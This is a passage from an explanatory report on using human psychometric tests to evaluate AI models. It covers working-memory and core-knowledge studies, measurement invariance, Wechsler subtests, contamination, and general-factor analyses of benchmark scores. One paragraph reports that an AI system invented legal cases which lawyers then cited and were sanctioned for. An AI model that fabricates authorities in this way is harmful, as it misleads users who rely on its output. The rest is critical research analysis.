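| Boxes, pictures only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Boxes, pictures and text | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Cards, text only | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Cards, pictures | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Raven's puzzles, pictures | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

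The best models matched people on text tasks but often fell behind when they had to use pictures. People had no such difficulty with pictures, and on Raven's puzzles they did worse with text. Nine volunteers got 43% of the multiple-choice items right in text, while GPT-5 got 54%.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the boxes, while models have difficulty using information they already have. The claim about people is well supported, since seeing the record raised their average score on the box test from 0.90 to 0.98, and they blamed most of their errors on forgetting.

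The evidence about models is less clear. When the researchers described the result of each guess in words as well as showing it, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the words added no information. This suggests GPT-5 could keep track of the boxes but had trouble reading the picture. In more than half of its guesses on the hard picture version, Claude Sonnet 4 named a box that didn't exist, so its score of 0.01 reveals little about its spatial working memory.

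The card-sorting results conflict with the AGI score, which gave GPT-5 no point for adaptation. In the newer study, GPT-5 sorted cards about as well as people did. Its scores on the hard text version imply about 49 turns and 8 errors, well under the 15 errors at which it would lose the point. The two teams probably used different versions of the test, and they ran GPT-5 with different settings, so both results could be right. But whether GPT-5 appears to lack this ability depends on details that the AGI score doesn't specify.

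Repeating a test can also change the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the easy picture version of the box test three times under identical conditions, and its scores averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38. A single run could have suggested either that it had the ability or that it didn't.

The study supports adding such tests to a battery. The models' overall results on the three tests correlated with their results on standard benchmarks, but their scores on Raven's pictures had almost no correlation with those benchmarks (0.09). A battery of standard benchmarks would have missed whatever Raven's pictures measure. That correlation is uncertain, though, because the study tested only ten models, and the human volunteers were few and mostly in their twenties. The models date from 2025, so their scores can't show that the best systems of late 2026 have the same weaknesses.

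### What people know from infancy

Some abilities are so basic that a test for adults normally has no reason to include them. Babies soon learn, for example, that an object still exists when they can't see it. Developmental psychologists call this object permanence, and use the term core knowledge for the basic grasp of objects, space, number and other people that appears early in life.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested whether AI models that take in images have this knowledge. They wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities that children acquire at different ages. To test object permanence, for instance, they filmed someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, then asked where the ball was. They put the questions to 230 models, the newest from early 2025.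 Here are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Ability | People | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88 | 57 | 53 | 74 |
| Seeing another's viewpoint | 92 | 55 | 43 | 74 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 75 | 59 | 57 |
| Understanding intentions | 82 | 88 | 85 | 35 |
| Using tools | 92 | 98 | 97 | 92 |
| Average of all 12 | 87 | 75 | 69 | 68 |

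OpenAI's models did better than people at understanding intentions and using tools, which children master later, but much worse at tracking a hidden object. Larger models had less of an advantage over smaller ones on most of the abilities children master early than on the later ones. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones at seeing another's viewpoint.

These results illustrate how a list of abilities borrowed from studies of adults can miss abilities on which AI systems differ. Nearly every adult has object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, so it can't account for much of the difference between adults. Among the models for which Li and colleagues publish separate results, scores for object permanence range from 28% to 74%. A factor analysis of AI systems might therefore reveal dimensions that could not have been found by testing humans.

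A model could score low on these questions and still have core knowledge. People got 12% of the object permanence questions wrong, presumably through carelessness or because some questions were unclear, and models could fail for similar reasons. Adding a short description of the relevant concept to the prompt raised the models' average accuracy by more than 6%, so some models may have knowledge that they don't use unless the prompt describes the concept.

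A high score doesn't prove that a model has the knowledge either. For 45 of the questions, the researchers altered the image to reverse the correct answer. For example, the original might show a bridge that only appears to narrow in the distance, while the altered version shows one that really does narrow. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, apparently because they had learned which answer usually goes with such a picture. Other models did the reverse. People did equally well on both versions, but almost none of the models did.

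The AGI score covers some core knowledge under other names. Its visual tests include spotting physically impossible events in a video, and one of its commonsense questions is what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete. But a model can answer the bottle question from its training text. A version of GPT-4 that couldn't process visual input earned full marks for commonsense.

All of these core-knowledge results predate GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on the easy picture version of the later box test, which suggests that some models have improved at following objects in pictures. But the box test is a different task, so this score doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would do on the questions about cups and bridges.

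### Abilities machines may not need, and abilities people lack

A defender of the AGI score could accept that it has gaps and argue that a machine doesn't need every human ability. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems. The argument is convincing for parts of the existing battery. A system that couldn't keep time to music or judge which of two notes is higher would lose a point for each, but it could still run a research project.

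A missing human ability counts, by definition, against a claim that a system has an educated adult's versatility. If the claim is only that the system can do a particular job, evaluators need to know whether the missing ability causes failures in that job. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated social interactions. They acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and they advise testing a system on the actual work before deploying it.

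The patients' histories support that advice. EVR's problems showed in his work and his marriages, and the PhD student's memory loss ended his studies. Neither man's scores on intellectual tests would have predicted these problems.

AI systems may also have abilities that no test battery for humans measures. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of sensing distance with lidar, which uses laser pulses, and generating images directly. Language models can also take in text without seeing or hearing it. The AGI score doesn't test sensing with lidar, but it does award 3 points for generating images and videos, even though a well-educated adult can't produce a realistic video on request.

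An ability outside the battery can't raise a system's score, and neither can superhuman performance in a part where the system already has full marks. GPT-5 has all 10 points for mathematics, so a successor could prove important new theorems without earning any more points for it. Two systems with the same total could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, including the harm they can cause. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define an AI that can create a pandemic pathogen and one that can attack critical infrastructure, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

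Neither list of ten covers what a system tends to do with its abilities, such as how willing it is to take risks or how well its behaviour fits human values. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies propensities and want evaluators to measure them separately. EVR's case suggests how much can depend on them. He could still reason and remember well, but he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation and lost everything.

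## Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

A battery could cover every important ability and still mislead, because an item that requires one ability in a person may require a different one in a machine. In a digit span test, for example, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the examinee repeats it from memory. A language model usually gets the digits as text that it can still read while it answers, so it only has to copy them.

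A test that measures the same thing, on the same scale, in two populations has measurement invariance. Psychologists often check for it when they suspect a test is unfair to a group, such as non-native English speakers. The same check can show whether it makes sense to give a model a percentile from a table of human results.

### What measurement invariance requires

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out a simple version of the usual model of a test score:

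score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

If ability is expressed in standard deviations from the human average, the intercept is the score an average person should get. The loading is how many points each extra standard deviation of ability adds. Noise covers luck and lapses of attention.

Suppose the average person can repeat seven digits, and each standard deviation of working memory adds one more. The intercept is then 7 and the loading is 1, so an examiner would place someone who repeats nine digits two standard deviations above average in working memory.

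Before applying that estimate to a model, a researcher would need to show that the item depends on working memory in models too, with the same loading and intercept as in humans. A model that copies visible text repeats nine digits regardless of its working memory, so the loading is 0 and the score contains no information about working memory. The formula would still place the model two standard deviations above average.

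The intercept can differ even when the loading is the same. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, kept instructions such as "Listen" when they gave human tests to language models, and some models replied that they couldn't hear. Suppose such misunderstandings lowered every model's score by two digits, whatever its ability. The models' intercept would be 5 instead of 7, and a model with an average human's working memory would score two standard deviations below the human average. A researcher could still rank these models against each other, but not against people.

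The formal definition, which Meredith published in 1993, is stricter. It requires that test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

Checking this requires scores from many models, because one model's score isn't enough to estimate a factor loading. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of the same few. Testing a hundred versions of one model may be more like testing one person a hundred times than testing a hundred people.

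Researchers have tried such checks with personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study of three models that tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. Invariance can also fail between models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four models that were imitating people from their demographic details. For each pair of models, between 16 and 22 of the 44 items had significantly different loadings.

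These results come from personality tests, so they don't show that ability tests fail in the same way. But Sühr and colleagues see a similar risk in MMLU, a widely used benchmark with 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. In an average over those questions, a 10-point gain in law accuracy would raise a model's score by 8.5 points, and the same gain in chemistry would raise it by 1.5. Two models with equal averages could therefore have very different knowledge, depending on how their developers trained them.

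### Wechsler tests for language models

In their 2024 study, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave ten models subtests from the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. They turned the questions into prompts, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers. The table shows how five of the models compared with people aged 25 to 29, as percentiles:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
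|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | Above 99.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | Above 99.9 | Below 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82 | 99.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Gemini Nano | 23 | 37 | Not tested (text only) |

The perceptual tasks included completing a visual pattern and saying what was missing from a picture. The researchers left out the speed tests because they couldn't give them to a model under comparable conditions, so no model received a full-scale IQ.

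All ten models repeated nine digits, the longest string in the test, which only 17.5% of people in the comparison age group manage. But one of them, Gemini Nano, a small model for running on phones, could reverse only three digits, while about 98% of people can reverse at least that many. Only 1% of people have such a large gap between the two tasks. Repeating nine digits is a sign of good working memory in a person, but it did not predict how well Nano could reverse digits. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some models had an advantage because they could see the full text while answering.

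The overall profiles were just as unusual. GPT-4o's working memory score was 92 points higher than its perceptual reasoning score, a gap found in about one person in a thousand. Human norms therefore offer almost no evidence about what to expect from a test-taker with GPT-4o's results.

These models are now old. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, wrote new items of similar kinds and made many of them much harder. Their digit strings run to 1,600 digits, and the model picks the right answer from four options. Here are some results for three Gemini models, as percentages of correct answers:

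| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining words | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Reversing digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Balancing scales, described in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The last of these skills rose from 53% to 80%, a substantial increase even allowing for the small number of items, though the researchers describe it as largely stagnant. They don't report how people did on the new items, so nobody can convert these results into human percentiles.

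*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) compares AI models with people on visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. At least half of its 1,391 puzzles use abstract shapes, and the rest use images of real objects. Twenty people took a sample of 300 puzzles and correctly answered 90% of the abstract ones and 98% of those with real objects. The best model on abstract puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 71%, and the best on puzzles with real objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78%. The models of mid-2026 had much better visual reasoning than those of 2024, but they still scored lower than people on these puzzles.

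The two sets of results also show how much a model's score depends on the test items. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% on the visual patterns that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote. It scored 60% on VRIQ's pattern puzzles with abstract shapes and 90% on those with real objects. An evaluator could report any of the three as the model's score for visual reasoning.

### Why the working memory scores disagree

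Most of the models in the 2024 study scored above the 99th percentile for working memory. GPT-5, a newer model, earned only 4 of the 10 points for working memory in the AGI score. The items were different, so the results don't contradict each other.

The Wechsler working memory subtests use strings of digits, strings of digits and letters, and arithmetic problems, all of which a researcher can type into a prompt. In the AGI score, only 2 of the 10 points for working memory are for text. The rest are for tasks such as remembering a set of voices, keeping track of a location and answering questions about a film. GPT-5 earned all of the points for text but only 25% of the others.

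Psychologists can use a few spoken tasks to represent working memory because people who do well on them also tend to do well on other tasks that require it. That pattern may not hold for models. GPT-4 got full marks for text in the AGI score, but couldn't process sound.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a model's context window as its working memory, so one could argue that copying text from it is a fair test. If so, a model's working memory is much larger than any person's, and nine digits are too few to test it. Longer strings do reveal differences between models, since Gemini 1.5 Flash got most of the reversals wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. But what limits a model at several hundred digits may have little in common with what limits a person at seven.

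### The dispute over human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and develop tests specifically for it. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Researchers who doubt that a human test measures the same ability in a machine give two main reasons. First, the test's items and norms come from a sample of people, and a model doesn't belong to that population. Second, the ability may not exist in the same form in a model. Psychologists developed their concepts by studying beings with bodies and social lives, and different concepts might better explain how models behave.

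Sühr and colleagues also object that a model could appear to have a normal personality by giving the same answer every time. Many personality questionnaires include reversed items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that strongly agreed with both would get 5 on one item and 1 on the other, for an average of 3. In one large human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a 3 would look normal.

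Misreading a score can cause harm. Language models' results on the bar exam received wide publicity, and a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. The exam doesn't need to test whether people invent cases by accident, because a person who knows enough law to pass would be unlikely to do so, but a model can pass and still invent them.

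Defenders of human tests reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that psychologists have spent a century learning how to test them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that human test batteries isolate specific abilities, whereas a system might complete a more general task by using a strength to make up for a weakness.

Burnell and colleagues also want to compare AI systems with people, but they would write new tasks and give them to both with the same instructions, answer format and tools. In a digit span test, people would then have the digits in front of them, as the model does. Nearly everyone would get a perfect score, so a model's perfect score would no longer look impressive.

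The two camps overlap. Olawale Salaudeen, a researcher at MIT, co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper by Sühr and colleagues, and Galatzer-Levy co-wrote the DeepMind framework. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that comparisons with people can be informative, but they object to treating a model's score as a measurement of a human trait.

That objection matters more for claims about an ability than for claims about performance on a test. Anyone can verify that GPT-4o repeats nine digits without a theory of working memory. But the claim that GPT-4o has excellent working memory, and will therefore keep track of a complicated negotiation, requires evidence that the test measures the same ability in models as in people. The AGI score needs this evidence because it reports results under the names of human abilities.

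Replacing human tests entirely would remove the human standard that any claim about near-human ability needs, unless adults took the new tests too. The new tests also don't exist yet. Sühr and colleagues, who call for them, list unsolved questions about how to build them, such as whether a model should count as an individual or as a whole population.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes keeping the methods of psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, but writing new tests for AI. These would measure how well a system acquires new skills rather than its accumulated knowledge. This would avoid some misleading items, but evaluators would still have to show that the new items measure the intended ability.

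Following a standard procedure doesn't show that a human test measures the same ability in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the CHC-based definition of AGI its top rating for testability, but notes that a reproducible procedure doesn't establish construct validity or measurement invariance in machines. For example, two psychologists could follow the Wechsler manual exactly and agree that a model repeated nine digits, yet both be wrong to conclude that it has a good memory.

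### When a model has already seen the answers

An otherwise valid test can fail because of contamination, which means that test items, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out.

Whether it matters that a model remembers an answer depends on the ability being tested. A vocabulary test is supposed to measure what someone has learned, so a model that learned a word's meaning from a dictionary deserves the point. But a remembered solution to a reasoning problem is no evidence of reasoning. This problem is older than language models. Chollet notes that developers could look at the puzzles in human intelligence tests, work out how to solve them and write the solution into a program, as one developer did in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY.

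One way to detect contamination is to reword the questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of the original items correctly but only 70% of the reworded ones, while people do equally well on both. If rewording removes all the benefit of memory, the model's true accuracy is 70%. To reach 90% on the original items, it would have to remember the answers to two-thirds of them, because it would get 70% of the remaining third right anyway. The drop in accuracy can therefore be much smaller than the share of answers the model memorised.

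A lower score on a reworded test doesn't prove that the model saw the original questions in training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which trivial changes, such as different names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores. A model might fail the new version because it relies on familiar phrasing. Either way, the original score overstated how well the model could solve such problems.

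Burnell and colleagues recommend held-out items, which evaluators keep private. But a private set may be harder than the public one, so people need to take both.

The VRIQ study shows how difficult a clean comparison can be. Some of its abstract puzzles come from public aptitude and civil service exams, with changes to the shapes or their arrangement but not to the underlying rule. The researchers wrote all the questions about real objects themselves. If models had memorised the public puzzles, they might be expected to do better on the abstract set. The results show no such general advantage:

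| Test-taker | Abstract puzzles (some adapted from public exams) | Real-object puzzles (all newly written) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 78% |

This doesn't rule out contamination. People also did better with real objects, so those puzzles may be easier. Many of the abstract puzzles were new as well. A model could also have learned a rule from a public exam and applied it to the altered version. A more convincing test would pair each public puzzle with a new one that people find equally hard.

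### Evidence that an item carries over

An evaluator who wants to use human test items for a model can check, among other things, whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treats more than 20 models as a class of students and uses their right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each exam question is for machines. Evaluators can then compare the order of difficulty for machines with the order for people.

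The order of difficulty for people often differs from the order for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between the two on most of its datasets. They matched better on the maths problems in *RIDE* (2025), where the correlation between human difficulty ratings and models' accuracy was −0.52. A perfect match would be −1, since accuracy should fall as difficulty rises. In the 2026 study by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, models defined rare words about as well as common ones, although their scores were so high that there was little room for a difference.

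Evaluators have to test people, not just ask a model, to find out how hard an item is for people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that models had trouble identifying the hard questions in a reading and writing test, and that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate their difficulty.

Errors can also show whether a model is using the same ability as a person. In VRIQ, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85% of the rotation puzzles with abstract shapes but only 35% of those with real objects. People scored 93% and 98%. The two sets of puzzles weren't exactly equivalent, but a person who can mentally rotate a shape can normally rotate a picture of a chair too. A single score for mental rotation would therefore misrepresent what the model can do.

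To study errors, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had models describe 209 of the puzzles before solving them. Claude Opus 5 described 86% of the puzzles correctly and solved 91% of those. The published figures imply that it solved about 90% of the puzzles it had described incorrectly, so its description was a poor guide to whether it would find the answer. A person who misread a puzzle would usually get it wrong. The model may have used details that it left out of its description, or the grading of descriptions may have been too strict.

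The most useful evidence is whether a score predicts performance on new tasks. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and moral attitudes. The scores were moderately consistent when the wording changed, but they didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with that behavior. These were tests of attitudes, so ability tests might do better.

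Kearns used existing AI benchmarks to estimate models' abilities, then checked how well the estimates predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis. Estimates that separated ability from model size predicted those results better than estimates from an established method that didn't. Evaluators could take a similar approach to working memory by testing whether models that reverse longer strings of digits also make fewer mistakes about who agreed to what in a long negotiation, and whether the digit scores predict those mistakes better than model size does.

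## Whether a single general factor justifies a single score

A composite score is easiest to defend if the abilities it combines are correlated across models. If the models that are good at mathematics are also good at reading and coding, a single number loses little detail, and changing the weights hardly changes the ranking. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, argue that a reliable general factor in AI test results would justify calculating a composite score, because people could then compare models overall.

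This argument supports ranking models, but not judging how close they are to a standard. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average model scored 72% on a test of commonsense and 18% on a test of school mathematics, yet the two scores correlated at 0.58. A model could be well ahead of the others on both tests and still get most of the mathematics wrong.

### How strong the factor is in AI models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published one of the first factor analyses of language models, using the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. Scores on most tasks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.56, but three factors explained the results better than one. The three factors were comprehension, which accounted for 33% of the differences between models, predicting the next word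 in a text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. A change to a model might therefore improve one ability and harm another, and a single score could hide both effects. The evidence is weak, though, because the analysis included only 29 models for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

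Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they narrowed from 3,862 on a public leaderboard in March 2024, mainly by removing near-copies. Their 12 tests were meant to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models.

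A factor of that size improves predictions but leaves them far from exact. Scores on a typical test in the study had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so guessing the average score for every model would give a typical error of about 20 points. Predicting from each model's position on the general factor would reduce that error to about 12 points.

Besides the general factor, the researchers found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. They did not find the four CHC abilities, and a statistical model that included those abilities produced impossible values, such as negative variances.

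Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten more recent benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing and are therefore redundant.

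*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) tested how well a single factor fits two versions of a public leaderboard. The fit was poor on the older version because some benchmarks were related in ways that one factor couldn't explain. For example, models that did better than expected on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, tended to do worse than expected on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The factor fitted the newer version better but explained less of the difference in scores. The published loadings imply that it accounted for about 77% of the differences on the older version and between 54% and 59% on the newer one, depending on whether scores were corrected for guessing.

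| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Federiakin, older leaderboard | 3,792 | 6 | 77% |
| Federiakin, newer leaderboard | 1,543 | 6 | 54–59% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| People, usual range | | | 40–60% |

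In most of these analyses, the general factor is stronger than it usually is in people. One reason is that the tests are more alike. Nine of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study used questions from the same benchmark, MMLU, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly interchangeable. None of the 12 tested spatial ability. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the factor, and they avoid calling it artificial general intelligence.

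The similarity of the tests can't explain the whole difference, since even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Ilić and Gignac also point out that AI tests contain less random error. Half of their tests had 300 or more questions, and a model doesn't get tired or lose concentration. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

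Krakauer's 90% comes from principal component analysis, which gives higher figures than factor analysis when a battery has few tests. If four tests all correlated at 0.5, the first principal component would account for 62.5% of the differences in scores, while a general factor would account for 50%.

### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer also examined whether the pattern has changed over time, using 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The data include 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores are missing. Only 19 models have scores on all five benchmarks in the main battery, which covers general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

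Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark:

| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, all abilities improved together in 2023 because every company was taking the same approach, training larger models on more data. Companies then began to specialise. Some, for instance, trained models to reason at length before answering, which helped more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts.

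The 64% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four models. Krakauer says this is too few for a statistical test and treats the result as a description of those models. As a check on the earlier periods, Krakauer shuffled the scores so that any correlation between benchmarks was due to chance. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores still reached about 64% in one case out of twenty, and with four models it would do so more often.

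The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it is based on eight models in one period and seven in the next, and Krakauer gives no margin of error for the difference. The tests could also have caused part of the fall, because correlations weaken when many models score near the maximum.

Subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark results made seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. Krakauer interprets this as further evidence of specialisation, with models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the component, so subtracting it leaves roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. These differences must add up to about zero, so a model that is above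 its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25.

Individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, which suggests they share something besides general ability.

### Why models are not like a sample of people

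In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because older pupils have bigger feet and know more words. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Release date has a similar effect among AI models. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to do better on every test.

In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% of the variation in school mathematics scores and 72% of the variation in graduate-level science scores. Even if the two scores were unrelated among models released on the same day, they would still correlate at about 0.58 (the square root of 0.47 × 0.72) across all the models, because both improved over time.

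Krakauer removed this trend by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The share of variance explained by the first component then fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore accounts for some of the general factor's strength, but a model that scores well for its date on one benchmark still tends to do so on the others.

Other common causes are harder to remove. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so two benchmarks may correlate because the same text helps with both. Developers also know which benchmarks the public will see, so a company that wants a high leaderboard rank can prepare its model for all of them at once. The resulting scores would look like evidence of general ability. People rarely spend months practising every subtest before they take an IQ test.

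The models in these studies are not a random sample either. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The population of models also changes so quickly that a factor found among one year's models may not exist among the next year's.

### Separating ability from size

Models with more parameters, the numerical values that developers adjust during training, usually do better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54. A general factor might therefore reflect a model's size more than any particular ability.

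Kearns studied this using 4,395 models and 19 tasks, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and solving logic puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor.

Kearns instead proposes including model size as a separate influence on each ability and assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. On a multiple-choice test, the smallest models do no better than guessing, somewhat larger ones improve quickly, and the best level off near the maximum.

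With both changes, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Simple tasks such as counting depended mostly on the first factor, and sarcasm and everyday judgements about cause and effect mostly on the second. The third was strongest in the largest models and mattered for tasks with many steps, such as following a series of swaps between people.

Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was an illusion caused by size, but the results only partly support this. A version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve broke up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still had a lot in common. Kearns also obtained better predictions for tasks left out of the analysis, but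 the improvement was not statistically significant.

Someone choosing between two models may not need to know why one is better at everything, because a composite can rank them correctly whether the cause is size, release date or a general ability. The cause matters more for predicting results on a new kind of task. If size is the main cause, a high composite suggests that a model will do well only on tasks where larger models do better.

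### Disputes over g and the broad abilities

Psychologists who treat g as a cause of good performance, not just an index of it, have suggested that it could be mental energy, processing speed or the efficiency of a particular brain network. Krakauer summarises the evidence in their favour. The general factors from batteries made up of different tests correlate above 0.95, and g strongly predicts education, job performance and health.

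Those who treat g as an index reply that a general factor could also appear because abilities help each other develop. For example, a child with a good memory learns words quickly, and a large vocabulary then makes new information easier to remember. Over time, the two abilities would become correlated even if they were unrelated at first. An index of such abilities could still predict job performance, since most jobs need several of them.

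Krakauer looks for signs of a common mechanism in AI models by checking whether the same benchmarks group together in different periods. The results are mixed. After subtracting the general component, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.92 among the models of 2023 and early 2024, but at only 0.13 among those of mid-2024. Scores in school mathematics and graduate-level science had a strong negative correlation in both periods. Each period included only seven models, so none of these figures is precise.

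Psychologists also disagree about how well tests measure the broad abilities of CHC theory separately from g. Consider the invented tests of vocabulary and reading comprehension, which each had a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and correlated with each other at 0.75. If a psychologist added the two scores to make a verbal index, the differences between people on that index would have three sources:

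| Source | Share of differences |
|---|---|
| General factor | 56% |
| Verbal ability that both tests measure | 30% |
| Skills specific to one test, and random error | 14% |

The index looks reliable because the two tests share 86% of what it measures, but most of what they share is g. Critics of CHC-based tests, including Canivez and Youngstrom in a 2019 article, argue that broad-ability scores often contain too little separate information for clinicians to interpret each one by itself.

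A defender of CHC theory can reply that subtracting g takes away part of the ability itself. Someone's verbal ability includes everything that helps them understand words, even if some of it also helps with puzzles. If g is only a summary, as Horn believed, it makes little sense to treat what remains without it as the true verbal ability. The broad abilities also change differently with age. Fluid reasoning declines earlier in adulthood than vocabulary, and a single score for both would hide that difference.

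If the critics are right, small differences between the ten parts of the AGI score might mean little, and the total would be more reliable. But their argument is about ordinary variation among people who have all the abilities to some degree, so it doesn't apply to a patient like H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories.

### A test that every model fails

A strong general factor can't show that a battery of AI tests has revealed every missing ability, because a test that every model fails has no effect on the factor. Here are invented scores for five models on four tests:

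| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Reasoning | Long-term memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 80 | 0 |

The first three tests correlate at 0.8 or 0.9, and their first principal component accounts for 91% of the differences between models. Adding the memory test can't change that figure. The memory scores don't vary, so their standard deviation is zero, and their correlations with the other tests are undefined because calculating them would require dividing by zero. Researchers therefore have to leave the memory test out of the analysis.

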